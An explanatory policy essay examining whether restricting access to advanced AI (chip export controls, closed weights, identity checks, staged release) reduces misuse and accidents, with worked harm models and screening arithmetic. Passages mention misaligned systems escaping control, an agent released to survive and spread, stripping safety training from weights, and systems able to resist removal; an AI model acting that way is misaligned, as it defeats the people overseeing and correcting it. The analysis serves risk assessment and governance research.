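# Does Restricting Who Can Access Advanced AI Reduce Misuse and Accidents?

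## The claim that limiting access makes AI safer

Governments and companies restrict who can have advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States requires a licence for shipments of the most powerful AI chips to China. Some developers let customers use a model over the internet but never hand over the model, and some require customers to identify themselves before unlocking a model's riskier abilities. These are access restrictions, meaning rules or practices that let some actors obtain AI chips, trained models or the use of models and deny them to others. Excluded actors are those a restriction aims to keep out, and admitted actors are those that keep their access.

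People restrict access to AI for several reasons, including commercial advantage and military rivalry. The safety argument is that some actors are more likely than others to cause harm with AI, so keeping it from them reduces the total harm. This argument depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false, including that someone can identify the dangerous actors before they act and that the restrictions keep them out.

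### Misuse and accidents

The claim has two versions, that limiting access reduces misuse and that it reduces accidents. Misuse is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. An accident is serious harm from an AI system that its developer or user did not intend. Accidents include loss of control over a misaligned system, which is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

The misuse version of the claim concerns people who want to hurt others but lack the means. For example, a criminal group that wanted to shut down a city's waterworks and demand a ransom could use a model someone else had trained, if it could find flaws in industrial software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites Aum Shinrikyo as a precedent for this type of group. The Japanese cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult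 had limited expertise, and the paper argues that a similar group with AI guidance could do far worse. The case shows that such groups exist and will act, but the added danger from AI is an inference, since the cult had no AI.

The claim also covers accidents, which can involve developers who mean no harm. For example, a company training a very capable model might fall a few months behind a rival, cut its safety tests short and put the model to work on its own servers, where the model begins to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) explains why a developer might go ahead even with a fair idea of the risk. The developer collects the profit from a release but bears only part of any damage. It will shelve a wildly unsafe system out of self-interest, and a very safe system does little harm. The paper calls the range between these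 a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for the developer to gain from releasing it but still too dangerous for everyone else. Any developer able to build such a system could take society into the valley on its own, so the argument is for having fewer of them.

A measure that works against one of these actors may do nothing about the other. Identity checks on the users of a hosted model might stop the criminals, but they wouldn't apply to the careless company, which is building its own model. A chip shortage might stop the company without affecting the criminals. The two dangers sometimes overlap. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a model with no direct use as a weapon may still be able to help with AI research. If it spreads, more actors can work at the frontier, and a joint pause becomes harder to arrange. Misuse can also cause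 a loss of control, as when someone deliberately releases an AI agent without safeguards and tells it to survive and spread, a case that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss.

### From chips to use

To train an AI model, a developer runs enormous quantities of data through tens of thousands of specialised chips, often for months. This produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that determine how the model responds to anything a user types. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, run it on suitable hardware and alter it, including to remove the safety training. Guest and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which removing it took a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers.

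The last step in the chain is use. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the models privately. If a model is hosted, the developer keeps the weights and can refuse or monitor the requests that users send over the internet. Restrictions can act at any point in the chain.

Chip export controls require sellers to obtain a government licence before they ship chips above a certain performance to particular countries or customers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule covers China and other arms-embargoed countries, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that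 buyers will pass chips on.

**Limits on remote computing.** A company that cannot import chips can rent time on chips in another country. BIS (2026) said the purpose of the November rule was to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another listed country.

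**Licensing of development or release.** A developer needs a public body's permission before it trains or releases a system that could be dangerous. This licence covers the model itself, unlike an export licence, which covers a shipment. The body can refuse if the system is too risky or if the applicant seems likely to abuse it.

With **closed weights**, the developer keeps the weights file secret, guards it against theft and offers the model only as a hosted service. Policy writers often call this "structured access". *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) repeats a comparison of this approach to a keycard that opens some rooms of a building but not others.

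In a **staged release**, the developer gives a model to a small group before releasing it to everyone, or gives different groups access to different capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes giving vetted users the high-risk capabilities and letting other people experiment through more limited channels. It models this arrangement on how medical databases such as the UK Biobank manage researchers' access.

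**Identity checks**, which banks call "know-your-customer" rules, require users to prove who they are, and perhaps why they need a sensitive capability. The developer can cut them off later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) combines these checks with logging for the most capable systems, so that every use has a responsible party.

The list leaves out some inputs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes that non-proliferation, a nuclear policy term for stopping the spread of a dangerous technology, usually refers to chips when applied to AI but could also cover training methods and data. American export law also does not cover every link. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule deleted an export category for model weights, which was part of a package that BIS had said in 2025 it would not enforce.

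### Where the claim came from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, made an influential statement of the accident version of the claim in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He compared AI development to a race in which every runner wants to be ahead but a single mine could endanger them all. He divided everyone who might build or deploy powerful AI into the cautious, who take the risk of misalignment very seriously, and the incautious, who do not. He hoped the cautious would always have enough combined power to contain the incautious, by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe.

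His proposal for limiting access was what he called selective information sharing. He thought cautious developers should publish safety techniques widely, show demonstrations of dangerous abilities to a chosen few, and let nobody obtain the weights of a dangerous model. This mattered, in his view, even if building a safe system took only about 10% more effort than building an unsafe one, because many developers might still not make that effort.

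Karnofsky did not want cautious developers to stop advancing their systems, because incautious ones would then end up with the stronger systems. His plan therefore depends on developers judging their own caution correctly, and he conceded in a footnote that a developer could easily persuade itself that its own systems were the safe ones.

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents the misuse argument in terms of national security. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that great powers can deter one another with threats, but that "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) are less predictable, so the only reliable course is to limit what these actors can do. To do this, they propose tracking chips and stopping chip smuggling, protecting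 model weights from theft and publication, and building safeguards and customer checks into hosted models.

The case for limiting access is modelled on the control of enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that chips resemble uranium because they are physical, countable and hard to make, and they cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. That supports the view that a group without chips cannot build a leading model. But it has little bearing on a group that obtains a finished one, which is why they think publishing the weights of a model with weapons-related abilities could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) finds the nuclear comparison weak for cyberweapons, which are cheap and easy to deny having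 used. They are also difficult to inspect, because revealing a secret software flaw destroys its value. The paper still recommends non-proliferation, along with heavy spending on defence.

People who agree that rogue actors should not have powerful AI can still disagree about who counts as one and which policies to use. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors in a way that excludes China, the main target of American chip controls. Morrison Foerster describes those controls as part of a geopolitical contest over military and economic power. Hendrycks and colleagues do want inspectors to catch chips smuggled to China, but they also hope China will guard its own chips against terrorists, much as Cold War adversaries cooperated over dangerous materials. They reject government licensing of AI, arguing that good practice changes every year and agencies lack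 the expertise to keep up, and prefer to make developers liable for harm.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, combine the misuse and accident versions of the claim. They warn that the spread of advanced AI to "rogue or incautious actors" could lead to man-made pandemics and major cyberattacks. But they also doubt that the actors who keep access would be safe. They rated each type of risk in several possible futures. If governments leave companies largely alone, they rate both misuse and loss of control "high". If the US government takes over AI development and keeps it from everyone else, misuse drops to "low", but loss of control stays "high" because the project would be racing to build something that nobody knows how to control. Only an internationally enforced halt scores "low" on both. These ratings are based on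 the pair's judgement rather than on measurement, but they show a difficulty for the accident version. Excluding careless developers does not solve the problem if no developer can build the technology safely.

### The case for wide access

Another tradition holds that AI becomes safer as more people have it, partly because it helps defenders. An AI that can find a security flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender, and there are many more defenders than attackers. A hospital or small software project without approved access has to protect itself with weaker tools. Barnett and Scher discuss a related programme called "defensive acceleration", which they associate with a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The aim is to invest so heavily in protective technology that attackers could do little damage even with good AI.

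*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that access controls fail once capable models are widely available. Controls on a hosted service do not apply to published weights, and restricted models can leak, or others can rebuild them. On this view, attackers will have strong AI regardless of the rules, and the practical question is whether defenders will have it too. Outside scrutiny also requires access. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* reports a finding by the researchers Bucknall and Trager that insufficient access to models often limits research.

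Another objection is that restricting access concentrates power among those who still have it, and they may abuse it. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (2021) argues that powerful technology in the hands of a few creates an imbalance and more opportunity for abuse. It gives the example of OpenAI, which set out to make its research available to everyone but built systems that needed so much computing power that only a handful of strong players could benefit, and then chose not to release them. Guest and colleagues, who favour restrictions, accept that limits on large computing clusters raise the same concern. They also note that an obedient AI system offers no protection when its owner has bad intentions, such as a totalitarian government that could use it for mass surveillance.

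Hendrycks and colleagues, who favour restriction, agree that a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but they deny that AI does so where the worst harms are concerned. A cure takes much longer to develop than an engineered virus takes to spread, and the software that runs power grids and water systems can go unpatched for years, sometimes because the firm that wrote it no longer exists. They exempt software that is updated frequently, such as the Chrome browser, so the disagreement is partly about domains, and someone could consistently favour wide access for finding browser bugs and tight control for virology. Barnett and Scher, who also favour restriction, add that threats of retaliation do not deter suicide terrorists, so defence would have to succeed against every dangerous technology, which they call a very strong requirement.

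Barnett and Scher give a weaker answer to the objection that restricting access concentrates power. They doubt that having many AI developers would spread power evenly, since great economic inequality seems likely anyway and would-be rulers could still resort to extortion. They call the net effect unclear. But they rate the risk of a lasting authoritarian order as "high" under a single American project and "mid" under light regulation, which is roughly what advocates of wide access have argued.

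Some proposals try to preserve the benefit for defenders without giving everyone access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three forms of "differential access" to AI for cyber defence: promoting its use among defenders, managing access by tiers of users, and denying access by default to all but a select few. All three require someone to decide who should get privileged access, and the paper leaves the guidelines for that decision to future research.

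## What must be true for a restriction to reduce harm

Suppose a government stops a company from buying advanced AI chips because it considers the company reckless. The company may be no more reckless than the rivals that can still buy them. It may get the chips through a middleman, or manage nearly as well with older ones. The rivals, which now have a lead to protect, may become less careful. Any of these could cancel the restriction's safety benefit. The safety argument for restrictions depends on seven conditions.

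### Seven conditions

| Condition | What must hold | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | At equal capability, excluded actors are more likely to cause harm than admitted ones. | Excluded developers skip safety tests that admitted developers run on similar models. | Both groups have serious incidents at the same rate. |
| Identification | Someone can pick out the more dangerous actors before they act. | Most people who misuse a model would have failed its identity check. | Most of them passed it. |
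| Effectiveness | The restriction really lowers the excluded actors' access. | Excluded companies end up with far less computing power than they tried to buy. | Smuggled chips or stolen weights make up most of the shortfall. |
| Uplift | Access adds to an actor's ability, compared with the best substitute available to that actor. | In a trial, people with the restricted model complete a dangerous task more often than people with open models and a search engine. | Both groups do equally well. |
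| Response | Neither excluded nor admitted actors change their behaviour enough to cancel the gain. | Admitted developers test as thoroughly as before. | They shorten their tests, or the excluded country builds its own chip industry. |
| Net balance | The harm avoided exceeds the cost of lost defensive and beneficial uses and of concentrated power. | Organisations without access fix security flaws as fast as before. | Hospitals without access suffer many more break-ins. |
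| Use of time | If the restriction only delays access, people use the delay to build defences or improve safety. | Water and power companies patch their systems during the delay. | The delay ends with the same systems unpatched. |

These conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Leakage is the share of restricted access that excluded actors regain by smuggling, theft, resale, imitation or their own development. A restriction with high leakage could still be worth having, for example, if the few people it stopped would have killed thousands.

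For misuse, identification and uplift matter most, because someone planning an attack is one user among a great many, and withholding a model achieves little if another tool would do the job. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk that open-weight models add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. The paper's test for marginal risk covers who the attackers are, how large the risk already is, what defences exist, what evidence there is of added risk, how easily defences could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk.

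A restriction can pass the uplift test and still be ineffective. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* gives the example of fake sexual images of real people. These are much easier to produce by adapting an open image model to a particular person than by using photo-editing software. But many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so the paper considers stopping their spread generally infeasible. It favours acting against the specially adapted models and the images themselves.

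Whether a restriction reduces accidents depends more on difference, response and use of time. Few companies can build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, and their names are public. It is much harder to know whether the excluded companies are more careless than the admitted ones, or whether the admitted ones will stay careful. The second question is the subject of formal models of racing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests one possible difference, which is that smaller states at war might deploy AI they cannot fully control, in conditions where people would struggle to notice or correct a failure. The paper calls this its most speculative hypothesis and does not estimate the risk.

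Publishing a model's weights may also matter less for loss of control than for misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. One of the two organisations behind the framework, Z.AI, publishes open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The framework does cover other accident risks. Further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and a fix for a flaw reaches only the users who install it.

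Restrictions are likely to stop working sooner against misuse than against accidents. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so chip controls can limit how many companies build one. But the cost of matching any existing model falls quickly. Toner thinks a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. An attacker who wants to break into a power grid needs only a model good enough for that, even if much better models exist. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 that put open models only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

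Limits at the frontier may also work only temporarily. Escaping a developer's control would also take only some fixed level of ability, even if no AI has reached it yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects that better algorithms will eventually let actors build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* similarly concludes that guarding training methods and data would delay a forbidden project at first but give no lasting assurance that it had stopped, and that company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

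### Adding up the harm

The conditions fit into a simple formula:

**Expected harm = the sum over all actors of (chance of access) × (chance of causing harm given access) × (harm added beyond substitutes)**

Effectiveness determines how far the first number falls for excluded actors. The difference condition concerns the second number, and uplift concerns the third. Identification determines which actors lose access. Changes in behaviour can affect all three numbers. The formula leaves out downsides such as weaker defence, which must be added to the total.

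In an example with invented numbers, the excluded actors would cause 8 units of harm without a restriction, and the admitted actors would cause 2. With 40% leakage, the excluded actors still cause 40% of their original harm. The admitted actors become less careful, and their harm rises by 50%. Defenders who lose access suffer 1 more unit of harm.

| Case | Excluded actors | Admitted actors | Lost defence | Total |
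|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Restriction, 40% leakage | 3.2 | 3 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Restriction, 75% leakage | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal groups, no restriction | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal groups, 40% leakage | 2 | 7.5 | 1 | 10.5 |

In the first comparison, the restriction cuts harm by more than a quarter, and the gain vanishes at 75% leakage. If the two groups start out equally harmful, the same restriction increases harm, because the rise in harm from the admitted actors is much larger in absolute terms. A tighter restriction would still reduce harm, since the total for the equal groups falls below 10 when leakage is under 30%. So a restriction can reduce harm even if the groups don't differ, but leakage and side effects must then be much smaller.

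In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to put estimates into a calculation like this one for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus and start an epidemic. He starts with the number of people at each level of education, then estimates how many could make the virus, how many of those would avoid being caught and how many would try in a given year. The last two inputs are the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

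Without AI help, Righetti put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He imagined an AI that could enable an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and could help them plan an attack. With no new safeguards, he estimated that the chance would rise to about 1.0% a year, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% range for deaths in the AI case was 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate for the AI case was 8,000 deaths a year.

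These estimates also suggest that few of the people able to make a virus would try. In the AI case, roughly a million people could make one without being stopped, but the model's figures imply only about one attempt every 20 years. A restriction aimed at this danger would have to cover a great many harmless people or identify the very few dangerous ones.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of cyberattack in a similar way. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage from a success. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time increased expected harm. The comparison was with attackers who used little or no AI, so it doesn't show how much harm one company would prevent by withholding its model if attackers switched to another. Human experts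 estimated the effect of AI for only one type of attack, and the team used language models to simulate experts for the other eight. The team advises against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having fewer actors may reduce harm even if none is worse than another. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who each can take some action alone, and who all want what is best for everyone. If the action is harmful, it takes only one person who is too optimistic to cause the harm, even if everyone else holds back. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will make this mistake. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, released some because he thought a few would do little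 harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In the paper's model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N agents sees V plus a random error and acts if the result is above zero. If each agent has a probability p of taking a harmful action, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four agents acts is about 50%.

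The same formula applies to accidents. If each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 3.0% with three developers and 9.6% with ten. An introduction to AI governance by AI Safety Fundamentals gives this increase in risk as a central reason for slowing the spread of dangerous AI.

These figures depend on each developer's mistakes being independent of the others', but developers who use similar methods may overlook the same problems. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that all developers make the same mistake, and each developer also has a 0.5% chance of making one of its own. Ten developers then give a total risk of about 5.4% instead of 9.6%. If all their mistakes were shared, ten developers would be no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one.

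AI models tend to make the same mistakes, which could matter if developers rely on them to check whether a system is safe. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors always rise and fall together. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree on the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more. Neither study measured decisions by developers, who also differ in their finances and in the governments they answer to. The results give reason to doubt that developers' decisions are fully independent, but they don't show how far the 9.6% should fall.

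Allowing only a few companies to offer advanced models also creates a risk, because more of the economy will depend on each company's models and a single flaw could cause failures in many places at once. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues that open models may reduce this risk because users can adapt them in different ways.

Developers also learn from one another. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the simple formula for a related problem, in which one company runs many AI subsystems and any of them might cause a disaster. If the company catches one trying, it will probably watch the rest more closely. A near miss at one developer could warn its rivals in the same way, if they hear about it. Competition could have the opposite effect, because one developer's haste could make the others hurry.

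Bostrom and colleagues also show that a perfectly rational agent would allow for the curse. Its decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that the action is a bad idea. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if it estimates the action's value to be above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* works through a case with 15 agents whose first impressions are right 75% of the time. A rational agent with a favourable impression would go ahead only about 15% of the time. With agents like these, the risk can rise or fall as the group grows, and a majority vote would reduce mistakes much faster. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can reason this way in most real situations. Both models also assume that everyone cares only about the common good, whereas AI developers stand to profit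 from going ahead.

Having fewer actors also makes it more likely that something good never gets done. In the same model, if V is +1 instead of −1, a single agent wrongly holds back about 16% of the time, while four agents almost never all hold back. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people who acted alone have often done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have objected. The curse is therefore a stronger argument for restricting things that could cause irreversible disaster than for restricting AI in general.

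### Misuse prevented and uses lost

Most restrictions on misuse also block some good uses. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) calls this the "Misuse–Use Tradeoff". Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The second is the percentage by which the restriction cuts misuse divided by the percentage by which it cuts legitimate use, which measures how well targeted it is. Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented for each unit of benefit lost, so a restriction is worthwhile if the result is above 1.

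For example, imagine a model that causes 20 units of harm and provides 100 units of benefit. The ratio of harm to benefit is 0.2, so to do more good than harm, a restriction must cut misuse by a percentage more than five times as large as the percentage cut in legitimate use. If it stops 60% of the misuse and 10% of the legitimate use, it prevents 12 units of harm and loses 10 units of benefit, a ratio of 1.2. If it stops the same amount of misuse but 20% of the legitimate use, the loss rises to 20 units and the restriction does more harm than good. This calculation covers only part of the net balance condition because it leaves out concentrated power.

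Anderljung and colleagues think that restrictions on capabilities, including who can access them, are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a way to target the restriction. Their strongest case is the design of new poisons. In 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and set it to look for them. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxins. It is hard to protect the public from such weapons once someone has made them. A hosted version of the program could show the most toxic results only to approved researchers working on treatments. But the two researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined group could do the same. The case for restriction would then depend on whether it reduced the number of people able to find such toxins.

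Their case for restriction is weaker for spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a message tailored to one victim, often posing as someone the victim knows. Such a message can look like ordinary marketing, so a model that refused to write it would also refuse many honest customers. Keeping records of suspicious requests would interfere less with normal use, and companies can protect themselves with better security.

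Besides blocking some uses, a strict regime is burdensome to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear non-proliferation has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. If building a dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper, governments will have to watch more and more people to enforce the same limit.

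### Adapting to wide access

Another strategy is to accept that dangerous abilities will spread and to make society better able to cope with them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions will become less practical as AI gets cheaper to develop. It cites an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3 by 2024. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually apply to small companies and perhaps to individuals.

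Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds of measure. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops that use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. If terrorists wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, for example, governments could agree to track and prosecute them across borders (avoidance), and utilities could use AI to find and fix their own security flaws (defence). Hospitals could keep backup power and cities could practise restarting the grid (remedy). All of these measures would still help after a restriction failed.

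But adaptation can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after the dangers were widely understood, so they recommend staged release to give others time to prepare. Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She opposes trying to keep such abilities away from people indefinitely but supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer by months or years. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help utilities improve their security.

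The disagreement is partly about how long a restriction should last and what people should do in the meantime. If nobody prepares, a temporary restriction mostly postpones the harm. Toner also warns that the buffer could be too short, especially if rapid progress in AI creates several new threats at once.

Her argument does not extend to loss of control, because society has little experience with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues suggest some ways to adapt to that danger, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions and removing harmful AI systems from positions of power. These measures would be most useful where people hand over control gradually and can still take it back. They would protect much less against a system that can resist removal, so the case for preventing such a system from being built is stronger than the case for restricting tools that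 society can learn to defend against.

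## Whether dangerous actors can be identified in advance

Developers that vet customers and governments that license chip buyers must judge who is dangerous before anyone has done harm. They can err by admitting someone dangerous or by refusing someone harmless. If dangerous applicants are very rare, even an accurate check will refuse far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

### Preferences, willingness and resources

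One way to profile actors is to ask what they want, how far they would go to get it and what resources they have. The danger comes from those who have harmful goals and both the will and the resources to pursue them. Someone who wants humanity to go extinct but would never hurt anyone poses little threat, and so does a violent group with no money or skills.

Actors' preferences can be ranked by how directly they would lead to catastrophe. A doomsday cult that wants everyone dead is at one extreme. Groups that want to shrink the human population drastically come next, since their success could bring down civilisation. A government that wants to win a war, or a company that wants higher profits, would raise the risk only indirectly. This last category includes almost every powerful organisation, so access decisions cannot be based on preferences alone.

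Preferences are also the hardest factor to measure. Some groups publish their aims, but a person planning an attack has a strong reason to lie on an application form. Past conduct, such as convictions for violence or attempts to buy weapons, is evidence of willingness to act. That helps with known terrorist groups and with states that have attacked their neighbours, but not with someone whose first crime would be the attack. Resources are easier to observe, because money, staff and laboratory equipment leave records. But universities have them too, and an actor's resources can change suddenly, for instance if a small sect finds a rich donor or gets a member hired at an AI company.

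This kind of profile suits misuse better than accidents, because none of the three factors covers how competent and careful a developer is.

### Screening for rare attackers

Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to use a model with advanced biology skills, and 10 of them want to make a weapon. If the developer's check catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the others, it would stop nine of the ten and admit one. It would also refuse about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one refusal in 1,100 would be correct.

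A refused applicant is still about 890 times as likely to be malicious as an admitted one, so the difference condition holds by a wide margin. But any one refused applicant is almost certainly harmless, which limits what the developer can fairly do. It may be reasonable for the developer to decline to unlock a biology tool, but not to report 10,000 people to the police as suspected terrorists.

The check is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of refusing innocent applicants. If each wrongful refusal costs $500 in lost work, the total cost is $5 million. The check then breaks even if the nine dangerous applicants it stops would have caused, on average, about $556,000 more harm each with the AI than with another tool. A would-be bioterrorist with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage represents an expected harm of $10 million, well above that threshold, while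 a swindler who would steal $20,000 is far below it.

The developer could wrongly refuse fewer people by giving everyone it refuses a second check, or by letting everyone use an ordinary version of the model and checking only those who ask for the biology skills. The table's figures depend on three assumptions: every check is equally accurate, a second check is independent of the first, and 10,000 people, including all ten attackers, ask for the biology skills.

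| Design | Attackers stopped | Attackers admitted | Innocent people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check for all 1,000,000 applicants | 9 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Second check for everyone refused | 8.1 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Check only for the 10,000 who want biology skills | 9 | 1 | 100 |

A second check that takes two hours per person would keep about eleven people busy for a year. It would probably also help less than the table suggests, because someone who fails the first check over an unusual work history may fail the second for the same reason. Checking only the people who want to use a sensitive AI capability would take much less time, but it works only if the version without that capability is no use to an attacker.

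The example also treats the ten attackers as separate people who apply once. If they belong to the same group, they need only one admission, and there is a 65% chance that at least one gets in. A single attacker who keeps applying under new identities has a better than even chance of getting in within seven attempts. The developer of a hosted model can at least cut off a suspicious customer later, which is impossible once the weights are out.

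### How well vetting predicts harm

A check that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses only 1% of other applicants would be remarkably good. Suppose a test gives every applicant a risk score, the scores of attackers and other applicants follow bell curves of equal width, and attackers score one standard deviation higher on average. Psychologists would call that a large difference. If the developer sets the cut-off to refuse 1% of other applicants, the test catches only about 9% of attackers. To catch 90%, it would have to refuse 61% of other applicants. Meeting both targets would require a gap of about 3.6 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores.

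The closest research concerns personality and misconduct at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors* combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people. It covered narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. People with higher scores did more to harm their employers or colleagues, and the traits explained a moderate share of the differences between people in this behavior. So personality tests carry some information about ordinary misconduct.

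It is less clear that dark personality traits can predict harmful behaviour. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine*, a review of research on these traits in organisations, found that most studies relied on self-descriptions collected at a single point in time. Few followed people to see what they did later, which is what a vetting officer needs to know. People also have more reason to lie when applying for a dangerous tool than when answering a researcher's questionnaire.

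Neither work tested background checks or security clearances. The accuracy of such vetting is hard to measure because an agency rarely learns whether the people it refused would have caused harm, and it sees too few attackers to calculate a reliable success rate. Even if a check had stopped nine of ten known attackers, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. Approved people can also turn out to be dangerous. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist with authorised access to anthrax sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

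The most dangerous people may be the hardest to detect. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, note that much of the research on psychopathy studies prisoners, who were caught. Someone equally callous but with good self-control may never commit an obvious crime. A common psychopathy checklist gives points for impulsiveness, although a cruel person who can wait and plan is probably more dangerous than an impulsive one. *Reimagining malevolence* makes the same criticism of existing tests.

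Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that are hard to cheat. They discuss asking former colleagues about a candidate, and perhaps one day scanning the candidate's brain for signs of pleasure at others' pain. They compare this to vetting for a top-secret clearance, in which investigators interview former spouses and neighbours, read medical records and sometimes use a polygraph. Such screening might be practical for the few hundred people with access to a company's most sensitive systems, but hardly for a million customers. They also warn that a government could misuse such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

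### When the applicants are states or companies

The problem of rare events largely disappears when there are only a few applicants. Suppose ten companies want to train frontier models and two of them are reckless. A check as accurate as the one in the biology example would, on average, stop 1.8 of the reckless companies and wrongly refuse 0.08 of the careful ones. Officials could also spend months on each company, visiting its offices and reading its test results.

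When a check covers only ten cases, nobody can work out how accurate it is, and each mistake matters much more. A country wrongly refused chips loses medical and scientific uses of AI for its whole population, while wrongly admitting a company might let it build the most dangerous system in the world. Judgements about states also go out of date, because a hostile government can replace a friendly one and inherit its chips and model weights.

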